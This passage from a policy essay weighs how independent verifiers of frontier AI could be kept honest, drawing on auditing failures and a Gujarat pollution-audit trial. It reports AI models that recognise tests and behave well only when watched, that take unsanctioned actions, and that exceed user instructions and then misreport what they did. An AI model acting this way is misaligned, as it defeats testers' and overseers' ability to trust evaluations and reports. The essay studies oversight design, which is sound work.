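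The ban on financial ties doesn't address Weil's main complaint, about fees. Accountants already held professional licences when Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001. Brundage and colleagues note that Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so an honest audit put both fees at risk. Allen's point about insurers is stronger, but it applies only if a developer has a large policy, and no developer has to buy one.

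### Certifiers in other industries

Supporters of paid verifiers often point to Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests products such as electrical appliances. Fire insurers backed its predecessor in 1894, when electricity was new and they were paying for the fires it caused. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, and the UL mark appears on 22 billion products a year. Weil says this still works because buyers are usually the people a product could hurt, so they look for the mark. That can't be the whole explanation, since a faulty heater can also burn down the house next door. UL also gets frequent feedback, because a dangerous heater it approves will soon cause fires. A lenient AI certifier could go years without a catastrophe that exposes its mistakes.

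Weil prefers the model of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars on how well they prevent and withstand crashes. Car insurers fund it, and they want accurate ratings because they pay for the accidents. But a test can be less informative than an honest tester thinks. In 2012 the institute introduced a test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Four years later it tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned the top rating on the driver's side, and only one did equally well. Some manufacturers had strengthened only the side they expected the institute to test.

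The case of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) shows how little a certifier may examine. PIP filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. European law required PIP to hire a "notified body", a private certifier designated by a government, and it chose TÜV Rheinland of Germany. TÜV made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, and never examined the implants or PIP's business records. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, when roughly 300,000 women worldwide had the implants. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, though they had to act on signs of a problem. EU law now requires surprise visits at least once every five years.

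Because PIP deceived its certifier, the case supports deeper checks more than it supports Weil's charge of leniency. It is directly relevant to certificates such as those for ISO/IEC 42001, which also cover a company's management system rather than its product. An auditor who sees only the model and documents that a developer has prepared for the visit could make the same mistake as TÜV.

By the time of the 737 MAX, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated so much certification work to Boeing's own employees that the company certified 96 percent of the aircraft's parts itself, according to Brundage and colleagues. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In internal surveys, 39 percent of the employees who acted for the FAA reported "undue pressure" from managers, and 29 percent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Congress restricted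 such delegation in 2020. An IVO would be more independent than Boeing's employees were, since it would be a separate company. But the case supports Weil's warning that a government can't supervise private checkers if it lacks the expertise to question their work.

### The Gujarat experiment

None of these cases shows how the same certifiers would have behaved if someone else had chosen and paid them. Duflo and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test this. Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year and measured pollution. The usual price was about $480, less than the estimated cost of taking the measurements properly, which suggests some auditors weren't taking them.

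The experiment covered 473 factories, most of them in textiles, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010, while the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that one.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
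3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The most accurate half received $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter received $700.

Near the end of the second year, engineers also rechecked some of the factories that hired their own auditors, which let the researchers compare the two systems.

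| | Factory hires the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29 percent | About 5 percent |
| Auditors' soot and dust readings that were just under the limit | 73 percent | 39 percent |
| Engineers' soot and dust readings that were just under the limit | 19 percent | 14 percent |

The new system reduced false reports by about 80 percent. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at factories that hadn't hired them, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors.

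About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower among factories under the new system, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. The worst polluters made almost all the cuts, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. These factories had the most to fear from honest reports, because the regulator threatened to close a factory or cut off its utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where it was slightly over.

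The result on false reports is very strong. The result on pollution is less certain, because a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of it. Capping their readings cuts the estimated effect to 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers tested the four changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed, though reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests the bonuses helped. Two years may also have been too short for auditors and the engineers checking them to start colluding.

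### What the trial supports for AI

The trial counts against Allen's argument that licences will keep verifiers honest. Gujarat's auditors already needed a licence, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for filing a false report. They also couldn't audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. They filed false reports anyway, probably because the regulator rarely checked them. A licence is a much better deterrent if someone repeats part of the verifier's work. In the earlier example, a 20 percent chance of detection would be enough to make honest reporting the better choice for the verifier.

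| Change in Gujarat | Possible version for AI | What the FRONTIER Act would do |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Government assigns each developer an IVO for several years | Developers choose |
| Payment from a central fund | A levy on developers pays for the work | Developers pay their own IVOs |
| Surprise rechecks | A second team repeats some of the tests on the same version of the model | The government may order another assessment but doesn't have to |
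| Bonuses for accuracy | IVOs earn more for serious flaws that a second team confirms | Nothing comparable |

Assignment and central payment would be the easiest to copy. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an IVO would. A levy could be small, such as 0.1 percent of revenue, which would be $20 million a year for a developer with $20 billion in yearly sales. Brundage and colleagues list several other possible payers, including insurers and large business customers, but don't recommend one because there is little evidence on how well each would work.

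Hadfield and Clark want private regulators to compete because competition gives them a reason to invent better tests. Random assignment weakens that incentive, because an independent verification organization (IVO) gains little from a better test if it can't win clients with it. Government could restore some of the incentive by assigning more developers to IVOs whose work holds up when rechecked.

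Bonuses for accuracy would be the hardest to copy, because two experts can reasonably disagree about whether a model's safeguards are good enough, whereas two engineers who measure the same chimney should get nearly the same number. If independent verification organizations (IVOs) earned more for agreeing with a second team, both teams would have a reason to stick to familiar tests. Bonuses for confirmed flaws avoid that problem, and many software companies already pay outsiders for finding security holes.

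Honest reports improved behaviour in Gujarat partly because the regulator punished the worst offenders. The FRONTIER Act would rarely punish a developer for an unfavourable report, so honest AI verifiers might achieve less than Gujarat's honest auditors did.

### What a clean test result can show

Even an honest verifier can report only what its tests reveal. Finding a dangerous behaviour proves that a model is capable of it, but not finding one is much weaker evidence that the model is incapable of it. Brundage and colleagues make this point about penetration testing, in which a company hires experts to attack its computer systems. If the experts fail to get in, a better-funded attacker might still succeed.

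Statistics can put a limit on what a clean result shows. If a model behaves well in *n* independent tests that resemble real use, then with 95 percent confidence:

Highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 1,000 tests without a failure, a model's true failure rate could still be 0.3 percent, or 3,000 failures a day if it handles a million tasks a day. A verifier would need about three million clean tests to rule out a failure rate of one in a million.

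The formula also holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which is no longer safe to assume. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or reward its answer. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of real tasks but recognises 90 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. It would fail one test in 1,000 on average, so 1,000 tests would have a 37 percent chance of finding no misbehaviour. If the model couldn't recognise tests, 1,000 of them would almost certainly find some.

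A developer can check a model by reading the reasoning it writes down as it works, but this check may be getting less reliable. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was better aligned overall than earlier models but harder to monitor through its written reasoning under some adversarial conditions. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI expanded its limitations section, which now warns that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A verifier that reported finding no failures without a similar warning would be claiming more than OpenAI does.

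### Tests that models have outgrown

A low score on a test of dangerous abilities can be reassuring if the test is easier than causing real harm, because a model that can't break into a simple practice system probably can't break into a bank. Once models pass the easy tests, that reassurance is gone. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a hacking test, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A model much better at hacking would get the same score, so the test can no longer measure progress. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4 percent on another test, ExploitGym, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. That test can still distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, but someone has to decide what score is dangerous.

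OpenAI ran into this difficulty before it released Astra. In August it said it "cannot rule out" that the model had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. By September it had concluded that Astra reached its critical level, meaning that with the right tools the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance (OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)). The broadly released version refuses advanced requests, such as writing a working attack on a software flaw, and OpenAI gave fuller access to a small group of testers.

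OpenAI treated an uncertain result as a reason for caution, and verifiers could adopt the same rule. If a developer had to show that a model lacked a dangerous ability, a test that had become too easy would count against release. But once everyone accepts that a model is dangerous without safeguards, the important question is whether the safeguards work. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that outside testers had mostly measured what models could do and had done little to test safeguards.

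### Who decides what a tester sees

Outside testers also need more than the public version of a model. If a model refuses to discuss pathogens, a tester can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it without access to a version that doesn't refuse. AISI used models with some safeguards off in the hacking exercise described earlier. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in that exercise.

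Such access was still unusual in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessors had about the same access as the public and put in a fraction of the effort of the best internal teams. The whole field of outside assessment probably employed only a few hundred people, and two of the best-known nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, had at most about 50 and 20 staff respectively. Repeating a fifth of every IVO's tests would require specialists whom the IVOs would also want to hire.

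Developers usually decide whether to admit a tester, and they negotiate what it may publish. Even a nonprofit that takes no money from a developer may therefore avoid harsh findings to keep its access to the next model, and changing who pays would not remove that pressure. The FRONTIER Act would help by legally requiring developers to give the IVO access. Weil's criticism tends to obscure this advantage over voluntary testing. An IVO that developers can replace would still have to worry about losing its contract, so a strong system would need both guaranteed access and a verifier that the developer can't dismiss.

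### The model OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing (CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026)). The tests showed that the model could go beyond a user's instructions and then fail to report accurately what it had done (IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026)). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026)).

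The decision shows that internal testers can stop a release at a company under heavy competitive pressure. It is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would handle a danger to outsiders. OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because customers don't want an agent that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work. It had also released GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so it had a new model to sell. A model that worked well for customers but made a biological attack slightly easier would be a harder test of OpenAI's priorities.

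An outside verifier probably couldn't have forced the same result, even if the FRONTIER Act had been law. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 about a month after GPT-6, so the verifier's six-monthly report might have come too late. To act sooner, the verifier would have needed OpenAI to give it the model or the test results in time, and OpenAI could have rejected its advice to delay. The government could have ordered a halt only if a catastrophe was imminent. An agent that sometimes exceeds its permissions has a serious defect, but it would be hard to show that the agent was about to cause a catastrophe.

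An insurer might have had more power under Weil's plan, because a developer could not legally operate without insurance. Agents that exceed their permissions are also likely to lead to ordinary claims, so the insurer would have had a reason to object. But Weil would let routine updates go ahead under the existing policy, and a developer could describe a move from version 6 to 6.1 as routine.

A verifier would have a better chance if the developer had to set its release criteria in advance. OpenAI chose its own criteria for GPT-6.1 and decided whether the model met them. If its published safety plan had prohibited releasing any model less honest than its predecessor, a verifier could have compared the two models' test results, and releasing GPT-6.1 would have violated the FRONTIER Act's requirement that developers follow their plans. The verifier would also need records from the time of the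 decision. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without them. But developers would have an incentive to write vague criteria, so someone else would have to judge whether the criteria were strict enough.
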